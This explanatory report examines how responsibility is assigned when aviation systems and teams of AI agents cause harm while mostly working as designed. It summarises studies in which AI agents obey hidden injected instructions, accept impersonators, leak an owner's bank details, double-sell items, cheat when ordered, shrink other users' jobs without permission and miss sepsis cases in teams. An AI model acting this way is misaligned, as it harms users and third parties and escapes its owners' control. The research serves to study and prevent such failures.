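The design problem was that TCAS might not change its order when one crew disobeyed. If both aircraft are descending, it should order the crew that is obeying to climb instead. The version then in use did so only if the aircraft were at least 100 feet apart in height, which two aircraft descending side by side may not be. Engineers had proposed a correction in 2000. The lower appeal court held the makers liable for leaving it out, but the Supreme Court removed that finding because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had prescribed the design. No maker could legally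 sell a different one, and units from different makers had to work together. The FAA approved an improved version of the correction only in April 2009.

This is fair to the makers, but it leaves nobody in the case answerable for the design, because the regulator that set the standard was not a defendant. A similar gap could arise wherever agents from different companies must follow one protocol, since a company that complies has a defence and it may not be possible to sue the body that wrote the protocol.

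The Supreme Court upheld liability on the other two grounds. The appeal court had found that the device failed to issue a reversed order when the conditions for one existed, although the BFU had found no evidence of a TCAS malfunction in either aircraft. The makers' guide for pilots also did not state firmly enough that an advisory overrides a controller, and the airline had based its own manual on that guide. Honeywell and ACSS objected that their device had not created the danger and had at most failed to remove it. The court rejected this argument, comparing TCAS to airbags and seat belts, which people buy to protect themselves against dangers that come from elsewhere.

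Three Spanish courts divided the fault for the same collision differently. The trial court put 60% on the control centre, 20% on the Tupolev's pilots and 20% on the makers. The appeal court held the makers wholly responsible, on the theory that the last barrier to fail was the final cause. The Supreme Court excused the pilots but thought the control centre and the makers were about equally at fault, since each was supposed to prevent the collision and either could have done so by working properly.

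Its treatment of the pilots differs from the BFU's, which had counted their descent as an immediate cause. The Spanish courts relied on the Swiss criminal judgment, which had considered the situation from the crew's point of view. The controller sounded as if he knew about all the traffic, so when he reported the other aircraft on the wrong side, the crew could reasonably think he meant a further aircraft that TCAS had not detected. The two findings are compatible because a manoeuvre can cause a collision without being wrongful.

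Each maker's share of the damages depended on where it had its headquarters. The court first divided the damages equally between the two companies. Arizona law, which applied to ACSS, allowed it to assign part of the fault to someone outside the lawsuit, but New Jersey law, which applied to Honeywell, did not. For every $1 million of loss, Honeywell therefore owed $500,000 and ACSS $250,000, and the families had to seek the remaining $250,000 from Skyguide. Skyguide had settled with families of victims in 2003 and 2004, but the families in the Barcelona case were still suing it in Switzerland.

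### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter on a pilot's evaluation flight collided with a passenger jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. PSA Airlines was operating the jet for American Airlines. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, completed its final report in February 2026. Its chair set out the analysis in testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters on the evening of the collision, although the supervisor had enough staff to separate the two positions. About 90 seconds before it, 12 aircraft were on his frequency. With separate positions, he would have handled the seven aeroplanes and a colleague the five helicopters.

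Two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about a jet circling to runway 33. Because of poor radio reception, the crew did not hear the word "circling", which would have helped them tell that jet from the four other aeroplanes approaching in the dark. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. About 20 seconds before the collision, just after a conflict alert sounded in the tower, the controller asked whether the crew could see the jet and then told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, blocking the words "pass behind that". The instructor again reported the jet in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation.

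The controller and the crew completed the handover twice, in the correct form. Investigators nevertheless concluded that the crew probably never saw the jet, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The crew had therefore accepted a duty without knowing that they could not carry it out.

The controller had little reason to doubt them, because pilots had kept themselves apart in this way so often that he expected it to work. His heavy workload also made exceptions harder to notice. Homendy cites a study in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to notice various abnormal events. The onboard collision-avoidance systems could not compensate, because they suppress orders to climb or descend when an aircraft is close to the ground. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, above the 200-foot limit of the helicopter's route.

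The NTSB placed the FAA's management of the airspace ahead of the actions of the crew and the controller. Its report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, finds that the FAA had put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route and had failed to act on earlier recommendations. It also finds that the air traffic system relied too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving. The board then listed other causes, which were the crew's ineffective visual separation, the tower team's overload and missing warnings, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of how far off their altimeters could be. It addressed 33 of its 50 new recommendations to the FAA.

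Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) describes the failures as many smaller issues, each perhaps harmless alone. That is true of the blocked words and the altimeter error, but less so of the route, which was designed with so little room that one crew's ordinary mistake could be fatal. The FAA had the data to see this.

The victims' families began suing well before the report was finished. Rachel Crafton, whose husband died on the jet, sued the government and the two airlines in federal court in September 2025. In its reply that December, the government admitted that it owed a duty of care to those on the jet and caused the accident by breaching it. It cited the controller's failure to follow the procedure for visual separation and the helicopter crew's failure to see and avoid the jet. It also suggested that others, including the airlines, might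 share the fault. American and PSA asked the court to dismiss the claims against them.

The government's admission concerned the people closest to the collision, whereas the NTSB's list of causes begins with the FAA's route. US law does not let the families use the board's report as evidence in a suit for damages. But the controller and the helicopter crew all worked for the federal government, so it was liable whichever side of the handover had failed. Victims of private systems will often lack that advantage.

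In March 2026 the FAA suspended visual separation between helicopters and aeroplanes in busy airspace around airports and required controllers to use radar distances, which returns the duty of keeping aircraft apart to the controllers. Reed Smith points out that families in future cases may cite the change as evidence that the old procedure was not safe enough. In Congress, a bill to require wider use of ADS-B, a system by which aircraft broadcast and receive positions, passed the Senate unanimously but narrowly failed in the House in February 2026, after the Pentagon withdrew its support.

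### Drones that private software keeps apart

No controller could talk to every delivery drone over a city, so the FAA plans to have private companies coordinate them with software. It proposed two sets of rules for this together in August 2025. Part 108 would govern drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, and Part 146 would govern the companies that supply the traffic data, called automated data service providers. The rules are not final. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 3 December 2026), the White House has been reviewing them since 10 July 2026, and the FAA has until 7 December to issue them.

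Under the proposal, a provider would need FAA certification and approval for the services it offers. One service compares flight plans before take-off so that two drones do not plan to use the same space at the same time. Another raises an alert if a drone strays from its plan. A drone company could buy these services or become a certified provider itself.

Under Part 108, the drone operator would remain responsible for the flight, and this duty would fall mainly on the company rather than an individual remote pilot. The company would have to keep to the agreed plan, respond when something went wrong and give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. With an approved plan, it would still have to avoid an aircraft that appeared in the drone's path.

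The EU has a comparable system, called U-space, under a regulation that has applied since January 2023. Member states choose the airspace where it operates. Certified providers must authorise each flight, identify drones in the air, pass on airspace restrictions and report nearby traffic. When two ordinary requests conflict, the earlier one takes precedence.

| | US proposal (Parts 108 and 146) | EU U-space |
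|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Low-altitude flights beyond the operator's sight | Airspace that a member state has designated |
| Provider | Checks plans for conflicts and watches for drones that stray | Authorises flights and supplies traffic information |
| Drone operator | Keeps to the plan and yields to aircraft that broadcast their position | Keeps to the authorisation and acts on traffic information to avoid collisions |
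| Crewed aircraft | In some areas must yield to drones if they do not broadcast their position | Must make their position electronically visible, unless air traffic control is handling them |

The EU's rules and the FAA's proposal differ mainly in how they treat crewed aircraft that broadcast nothing. The EU requires their pilots to make themselves electronically visible before they enter U-space. The FAA's proposal would let them fly without the equipment, but they would lose their right of way over drones in some places. Ryan explains that all crewed aircraft would keep right of way near airports and heliports during arrivals and departures, in the controlled airspace around larger airports, and over the most densely populated areas.

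The US approach is defensible because a small drone has difficulty detecting an aircraft that sends no signal, and the aircraft's owner can buy a transmitter. But a pilot without one would have to spot a small drone by eye and give way to it. The helicopter crew near Washington had a similar duty, but toward a much larger aircraft. The FAA reopened public comment on this part of the proposal in January 2026, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

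The EU rules require service providers to have arrangements to cover their liabilities. This makes a victim more likely to be able to collect from a provider at fault, but it does not establish fault. Suppose two delivery drones use different providers. The first provider approves a route but is slow to share it. The second provider, unaware of this route, approves one that crosses it. Both drones fly exactly as approved and collide above a street.

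If the rules set a deadline for sharing plans, the first provider missed it and is the obvious party to hold responsible. Without a deadline, each provider can say it checked every plan it had. The operators had a duty to avoid a collision, but they may have relied on traffic information from the same two providers. Unlike the families in Washington, the injured pedestrian would face up to four companies, each with a reason to blame the others.

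### Where assigned duties settle the question

Assigned duties work best when one party holds the duty and has the means to perform it. The Boeing's captain had a clear order and followed it, which protected him from blame even though his descent contributed to the collision. Assigned duties also allowed the Swiss court to hold managers responsible who had not been in the control room, because staffing was their job.

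When two duties conflict, there has to be a rule for which takes priority. Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller instructs them otherwise, unless following it would be too dangerous. This priority makes sense because TCAS coordinates both aircraft, whereas the controller at Überlingen had spoken to only one of them and did not know what the other crew would do.

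Even with a priority rule, the controller does not automatically learn of an override. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their descent, partly because the captain was briefly alone at the controls and the radio frequency was busy, and the controller then missed the message. The BFU therefore also recommended that TCAS send its advisories to the ground automatically. Similarly, if a software agent may override a shared controller in an emergency, the controller should receive notice of the override directly. Otherwise it may keep directing the other agents as if the first were still following its instructions.

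Handovers need a further safeguard, because a crew's acceptance of a duty is poor evidence that they can carry it out. The helicopter crew accepted the duty twice within two minutes. A stricter rule would leave the duty with the controller until something other than the crew's word confirmed that they had identified the right aircraft, such as a shared display showing which one they had selected. This would add delay and reduce airport capacity, and visual separation was attractive largely because it avoided both. Where nobody can make such a check quickly enough, the FAA's solution of not handing over at all is safer.

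Even when each party's duties are clear, courts can disagree about how much each should pay. The Spanish courts agreed on most of what had happened at Überlingen but differed on the makers' share of the fault, putting it at 20%, 100% and 50%.

Fixed roles also cover only the dangers somebody thought of. In the delivery marketplace, no rule made anyone responsible for the total number of requests. A one-sentence rule giving the operator that duty would have made it the first party for the owners of the spoiled food to pursue. Aviation has many such rules because investigators have spent decades adding them after accidents. Operators of newer systems have had far fewer accidents to learn from.

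## How AI agents that work as designed cause harm together

Because there are few accidents to study, researchers put many AI agents into one shared system and watch what goes wrong. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic says that many more real encounters between agents are imminent, but that it is still very unsure what they will look like at scale.

The experiments also help assign responsibility, because researchers can change one thing and run the system again. If changing one agent prevents the harm, whoever built or instructed that agent could have prevented it alone. If only a change to the shared rules works, only whoever sets those rules could have prevented it. It is hard to blame a party that could not have prevented the harm, though being able to prevent it does not prove that a party was careless.

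### Agents that all choose the same option

AI agents can overload one system while another sits idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. In one version, the agents could see how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. All 16 agents chose A, which completed six jobs. The ten rejected agents then all switched to B, which completed two, and the remaining eight all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. The accurate counts had led the agents to move together. When the researchers hid the counts, the rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the group finished sooner.

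In another version, server A failed and recovered, but the status report still listed it as down. Nine jobs remained, with one round left. The researchers showed the agents a record of a successful request at A and a description of how A could recover. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose A in all 24 runs. A completed six jobs and B was unused, although the two servers together could have completed eight.

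A single agent could have improved this result by choosing B. It would have been certain to finish its own job, instead of having a two-in-three chance at A, and the group would have completed seven jobs. But all nine agents had received the same prompt, so a designer who rewrote it to recommend B might have sent all nine there, and B could complete only two jobs.

The agents needed a reason to act differently from one another, so the researchers put a number in each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread their requests across both servers and completed more jobs when the numbers within a group differed than when they were all the same. The operator is the obvious party to assign such numbers, since it deals with every agent.

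### A simulated market crash

When agents in a market sell at the same time, the price falls, which can prompt more agents to sell. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) measured how strong this feedback could become if language models made the trading decisions.

They first tested how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. In each test, the model received a snapshot of the market in which it held 300 shares, and replied with an order to buy, sell or hold. The snapshots covered three stocks and nine price changes over the previous five minutes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise. The position was either new or already 3% below its purchase price. Half of the snapshots contained a fake headline, an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Each model answered each of the 108 snapshots three times.

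DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Without the headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

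The researchers also tested the models on real hoaxes. All three sold everything in response to a fake press release from 2000 that had cut the market value of the company Emulex by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes. When shown a 2013 tweet from the hacked account of the Associated Press, Luna usually replied that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold 96% of the time when the tweet mentioned "the President", but only 28% when it named Barack Obama, as the original had. When Gemini did not sell on the original wording, it usually mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. It had probably recognized the old hoax, which would not help it detect a new one.

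Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one stock worth $100 a share. Some traders bought whenever the price was below $100 and sold whenever it was above, which pulled the price back toward $100. The researchers added up to 800 agents, each of which had 300 shares and made one decision every four minutes. The agents bought and sold with the probabilities measured for one of the models. The researchers ran each setting 50 times with different random noise and counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

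After ten minutes, one of three shocks hit the market: the fake headline, a moderate sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or a larger, faster sale that produced a fall about as deep as the one in 2010. The table shows the average deepest fall with agents that traded like DeepSeek.

| | Fake headline | Moderate sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
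| 400 agents, exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, headline needs a second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, halt and loss limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

With 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in every run, whichever model the agents followed, mostly because they sold so quickly. Together they held 120,000 shares, the same number as in the moderate sale. That sale was spread over ten minutes and the market fell 2.6%, but the agents sold within a single four-minute cycle. The number of agents also mattered. The headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% with 200.

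In the headline runs, whoever published the false report acted wrongly, but the other two shocks involved no attacker and no lie. In the 2010-sized crash, the first fall pushed the agents' positions into loss, which made the DeepSeek agents more likely to sell, and their sales pushed the price down further. This effect depended almost entirely on the model. Gemini agents deepened the fall only to 10.8%, and Luna agents did not deepen it at all.

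### Which controls stopped the crash

The automatic halt froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. Both worked outside the language model, so they could act without waiting for its answer. Together they prevented the agents from causing or deepening a crash.

The exchange pause, Limit Up-Limit Down, did not start in any of the 300 headline runs. The agents' sales arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average price that sets its band fell along with the price. The pause did start in the 2010-sized crash, where it reduced the damage but did not remove it.

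Anyone who designs an agent in isolation should worry that a stop-loss order, which looks prudent to a single investor, can cause a crash when many agents use one. When the researchers replaced the loss limit with a stop-loss order at the same 3%, 400 of 450 shocks turned into price falls of more than half, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits.

A single investor could have done almost nothing to prevent the crash, because switching off one agent would have left 399, and the headline crashed the market in every run with 300. A broker with hundreds of such customers could have done far more, since the halt and the loss limit need only prices and positions, which the broker can see. The company behind a model that hundreds of agents use could also have done far more, because changing the model would change all their decisions. The exchange might also have designed a better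 pause, but Wang and Saxena did not test one. They also did not test how many agents could go without the controls before the crashes returned.

The missing controls are basic ones. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that described a halt mechanism independent of the language model. Seven of the designs had public code, and none of that code enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model.

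The simulation is limited to one share with a fixed true value, in a market thin enough that a sale of about $12 million moves the price by 2.6%. Deeper markets needed proportionally more agents to crash. The agents' shared four-minute cycle also matters a great deal. When the researchers gave each agent its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, though 600 still did so in 97%. Mixing the three models helped less, since 200 agents still caused a crash in 92% of runs.

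The trading probabilities came from only nine answers for each market situation. The small sample had little effect on the main result, and a check in which Luna made live decisions gave the same crash rate as the measured probabilities. The sample size mattered more for the moderate sale, where the crash rate for some groups depended heavily on which answers the researchers happened to draw. In a market five times deeper, it took 1,500 agents to crash the price every time, about 1% of the agentic accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. But all 1,500 would have to trade the same share on the same model's decisions.

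### Fast offers and double promises in marketplaces

Agents that share a habit can also distort a market without crashing it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants or contractors. The smaller version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase met a customer's need only if the business offered everything the customer wanted, such as crispy flautas and live music. The researchers measured customer welfare as the value of met needs minus the prices paid.

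GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the search tool returned the three best matches, but did worse with ordinary search. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 also lowered welfare, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer that arrived, doing so 60% to 100% of the time. This gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. A restaurant with better food but a slower agent would lose its customers even though everyone had followed the rules.

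A customer could avoid the problem alone by using an agent that waits for several offers before choosing, but the slow restaurant could not, because its sales depend on how other people's agents choose. The operator could protect both by collecting offers for a few seconds and delivering them together. The researchers tested neither remedy, but they showed that better search, which is also the operator's job, raised welfare. The models date from 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. The market was also static, whereas businesses in a real one would learn that faster offers win sales and compete on speed, which could make the distortion worse.

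The researchers gave some businesses in the study dishonest descriptions, with invented awards or hidden instructions telling customers' agents to choose them. Models that were recent at the time mostly resisted, but with GPT-4o and two small open models, the hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a second-hand marketplace whose rules left a gap. They ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents on one model. They then continued copies of each market for a week, with one of five models controlling the same 20 agents. Those agents had ordinary instructions, extra sales and purchase targets with deadlines, or orders to cheat. They ran 45 continuations, one for each combination of market, model and instructions.

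The researchers looked for six kinds of failure:

- overstating an item's condition
- listing an item the seller does not own
- promising one item to several buyers
- confirming a deal too early
- sharing personal details or moving the deal off the platform
- making false claims about reputation

The gap in the rules was that the platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. A seller with one tablet could therefore promise it to two buyers, and each sale would look normal on its own. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried this, 71 times in total. When new instructions added deadlines, the total rose to 107, although they did not ask the models to break any rules.

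A double promise is a fault in the seller's agent, not emergent harm, and several parties could have prevented it. Users made double promises more common by setting deadlines. Some models made them less often than others, but no model avoided them entirely. The platform could have reserved each item after the first accepted offer. That should stop double promises whatever model a seller uses, though the researchers did not test this. A weak check would not be enough. During the first 30 days, the platform blocked some listings whose titles did not match the seller's inventory, but in the GPT-5.4 mini market 205 of 225 attempts to list items the seller did not own still got through.

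When users order their agents to cheat, the wrongdoing starts with the user. Under these orders, the share of sellers' deals that went through with a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%, and average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent. With GPT-5.4 the share reached 55.5%, but with GPT-5.5 it rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%. Model makers therefore have some power over what a dishonest user can achieve.

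### Messages that arrive too late

At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their descent, but the controller missed the message. Software agents can fail in the same way at a handover. *Worse Together* compares a coordinator, which is a single agent that serves every user, with teams of separate agents that can message one another, across 77 scenarios in four settings. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

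| Setting | Coordinator | Separate agents | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead agent that set priorities |
| Programmers sharing a queue for code changes | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the priority order |
| Patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% | Stricter booking instructions for every agent |
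| Friends sharing a food order or trip booking | About twice the team's rate | | A check that made agents read their messages before paying |

The handover problem is clearest in the shared orders. One user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and that user's agent had to get it to whichever agent would pay. In 94% to 99% of completed orders, the request had been sent to the paying agent. But when that agent paid, the request was in its context, the text it was working from, only 47% to 67% of the time. The software delivered messages between turns, so an agent could pay while a message was still waiting to be delivered. When that happened, the final order matched the request far less often.

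The researchers reran the failed orders with different changes. When they repeated the orders unchanged with Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded through chance alone. Letting only one lead agent pay was hardly better, at 47.4%. When the platform blocked payment until the agent had read all its messages, 73.1% succeeded. Changing the shared rules was therefore much more effective than changing who paid, and the platform was the party that could have changed them.

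At the clinic, an agent could get an urgent patient seen that day only by moving someone else's routine appointment. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead, and Claude Sonnet 5 agents often suggested a waiting list or self-care. When the researchers instructed every agent to book a same-day visit and to act on information from other callers, the success rate with Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, higher than the coordinator's rate. Those who write the agents' instructions could therefore have prevented most of these failures without changing the calendar. All the agents received the new instructions at once, so the result does not show whether a patient would have benefited if only their own agent had been better.

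An investigator who finds that an agent misbehaved has not necessarily found the cause of the harm. In the shared computing budget, agents on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference still usually completed more valuable work. In the shared orders, at least one agent overrode a user's request in 65% to 77% of runs, and Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half. The researchers could not show that either behaviour caused the poor results.

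### Leaving the check to somebody else

In the shared computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to 16. Similarly, people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, a pattern psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this could explain why teams of agents sometimes behave less safely than one agent on the same model. In the main task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coders.

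The task had two conflicting goals. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, which were fatal if missed, and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, that comes to $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose how many missed cases to accept.

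With Claude Mythos Preview, the program built by a team of agents caught a share of sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower than that of the program built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one point with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1. The gap was not always bigger with stronger models. When agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict how a team of agents will behave by testing one agent.

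The sepsis team could cause harm without any coder breaking an instruction. Each coder could finish its own part without running the whole program on real patient data, and some that noticed a problem left it alone because it lay outside their part. The researchers used a language model to read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, whether any had discovered harm, and whether any had tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents did 24 points better than teams, but the gap shrank to four points after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker for the news recommender, but it is consistent with the agents' records.

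Most of the obvious remedies, including reviewers, safety reviews and a group chat, were unreliable. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap with the single agent either. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone and to make one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file. In the sepsis case, this brought the teams back to the single agent's level. A similar arrangement, with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command, also worked for teams writing consulting proposals with Opus 4.1.

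This remedy changes one agent's job, but no coder could have taken on the authority by itself. The team's designer has to grant it, and is therefore the party that could have prevented the harm. The study used only Claude models, and teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

A second agent is also a poor check if it relies on the same evidence as the first. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed two agents, pretending to be their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and account on Discord, a messaging service. The agents asked whoever was using the Discord account to confirm their identity, accepted the answer, and treated their agreement with each other as extra assurance. They reached the right conclusion, but a thief who controlled the account could have given the same answer.

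### A conversation that nobody ended

The same study shows how responsibility can become unclear even when the events are simple. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. The agents had their own email accounts and could run commands on their own virtual machines. One researcher, who was not their owner, asked two of the agents to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. The two agents also designed a coordination protocol, and one set up a recurring task to check for new messages indefinitely.

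The harm was small, and each agent did what the researcher had asked. If they were at fault, it was for accepting an open-ended request from someone who was not their owner. Other cases involved clearer misbehaviour. One agent gave out an unredacted email containing its owner's bank details and social security number. Another accepted rules that an outsider had planted and could edit later, then sent the link to them to a second agent unprompted.

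*Agents of Chaos* leaves open who should answer for such events, and warns that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action sets off another's. The nine-day conversation is one of the easier cases because it could continue only while both agents kept replying. Whoever configured either agent could have ended it by limiting that agent's replies, whereas none of the seven delivery firms could have stopped the harm in their case alone.

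## Tracing a failure through the records of AI agents

The researchers in those experiments could read every message and run the system again. After a real failure, investigators depend on whatever records the parties kept, and each party may hold only some of them.

### What a usable record contains

In the delivery marketplace, each firm's log would show only its own 22 requests a second and the replies. The marketplace's log would show the total of 154, but probably not why each agent kept sending. An investigator would need both kinds of log, and the marketplace's rules as they stood that morning, to tell whether the operator had set no cap or one that failed.

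| What the record should show | In the delivery marketplace |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted | The booking agent and its software version |
| For whom it acted | The delivery firm, and whoever gave the instruction |
| What it received and passed on | Replies from the marketplace, and the requests that followed |
| Which version of the shared rules applied | The terms in force that morning, with no cap |
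| What the coordination layer did | The total load, the growing backlog and the lost bookings |

A log of an agent's actions looks complete even without what the agent received, so that information is easy to leave out. In the shared food orders in *Worse Together*, some agents paid before another user's request had reached them. A log of sent messages would show that the request had been sent, which makes the paying agent look careless. Only a record of the text the agent was working from would show that it did not yet have the request.

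The record must also identify whose request an agent was carrying out, as well as who owns the agent, because the agents in *Agents of Chaos* sometimes obeyed people who did not own them. The clocks must be synchronized too, because wrong time stamps, like those on some share quotes in the flash crash, would make it hard to put seven firms' logs in order.

### What current standards record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives log entries common names, so that software from different companies can produce comparable records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's ID, name and version, the conversation it took part in, the model it used and any error that ended the operation. Software should record the contents of messages and the agent's instructions only if somebody turns that on. The standard fields for agents do not include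 the person or firm an agent acts for, or the version of any rules it shares with other agents. A company can add such fields, but another company's software may not recognise them.

OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are still changing. The database company Greptime (2026) lists recent additions for tracing calls made through the Model Context Protocol and for recording a whole workflow, which would help show what an orchestrator did. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions into a separate repository, which still had no official release of its own on 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

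A message sent through the Model Context Protocol or Agent2Agent becomes evidence only if somebody stores it, so these protocols do not fill these gaps by themselves. When no one operates the protocol centrally, whether messages are stored depends on the users at each end.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on common standards through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which aims to help agents work securely for users and with one another. One of the initiative's three pillars includes research on agent identity, according to CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST also requested comments, due by 9 March 2026, on how to audit agents and keep their actions traceable.

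These requests for ideas do not yet tell a company which fields to record. WorkOS, which sells identity software, points out that NIST has left open what should happen when one agent starts a second agent that calls a third. It is also hardest to establish whom an agent acted for in such a chain, because the third agent's log may list only the second.

### Defining failure attribution

A full record can be very long, so researchers have started using language models to read it. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step from the transcript of a failed job. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) formally define the task, following earlier work, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.

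Number the steps of the transcript from 1 to *L*, and let *a*(*i*) be the agent that acted at step *i*. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now imagine correcting step *i*, leaving the earlier steps as they were and letting the later ones adjust. If *Z* changes from 1 to 0, the error at step *i* was decisive. When several errors qualify, the earliest one counts:

- decisive step *d* = the smallest *i* for which *Z*(run with step *i* corrected) = 0
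- responsible agent = *a*(*d*)

Suppose one agent misreads a revenue figure at step 3 of a financial report, and a second agent, whose job is to check the figures, approves it at step 5. Correcting either step would have kept the wrong figure out of the report. Under the definition, the failure is traced to step 3 and the agent that misread the figure.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. A mistake that a designated checker could still catch has not yet made failure inevitable, so under this definition the failure here would be traced to the checker at step 5. One Spanish court reasoned similarly about Überlingen when it held the makers of the collision-avoidance device wholly responsible because their device was the last barrier to fail.

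Both definitions can help an engineer, who may want to repair either the reading or the check. But different agents are responsible under each definition for the same events, so the label "responsible agent" depends partly on a convention. The label also refers to software, so somebody still has to work out which company or person is responsible for that software.

### How accurate the methods are

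The first benchmark for this task was Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains transcripts of 184 failed runs, 126 of them from automatically assembled teams, with an average of nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team led by an orchestrator, and average 29 steps. In tests like those Chen and colleagues later ran, models identified the right agent a little over half the time and the right step only about 13% of the time.

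One reason was that the transcripts contained what agents produced but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues judged that this made reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the cases. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures with complete inputs, agent settings and system designs. The best method that only read these records named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3%. Step accuracy fell to 19% without the inputs, and rose to 33.3% when parts of the failed job were rerun to test suspected errors.

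Those figures apply when the investigator knows the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the same reading method found the right agent in 59.1% of cases and the right step in 26.1%.

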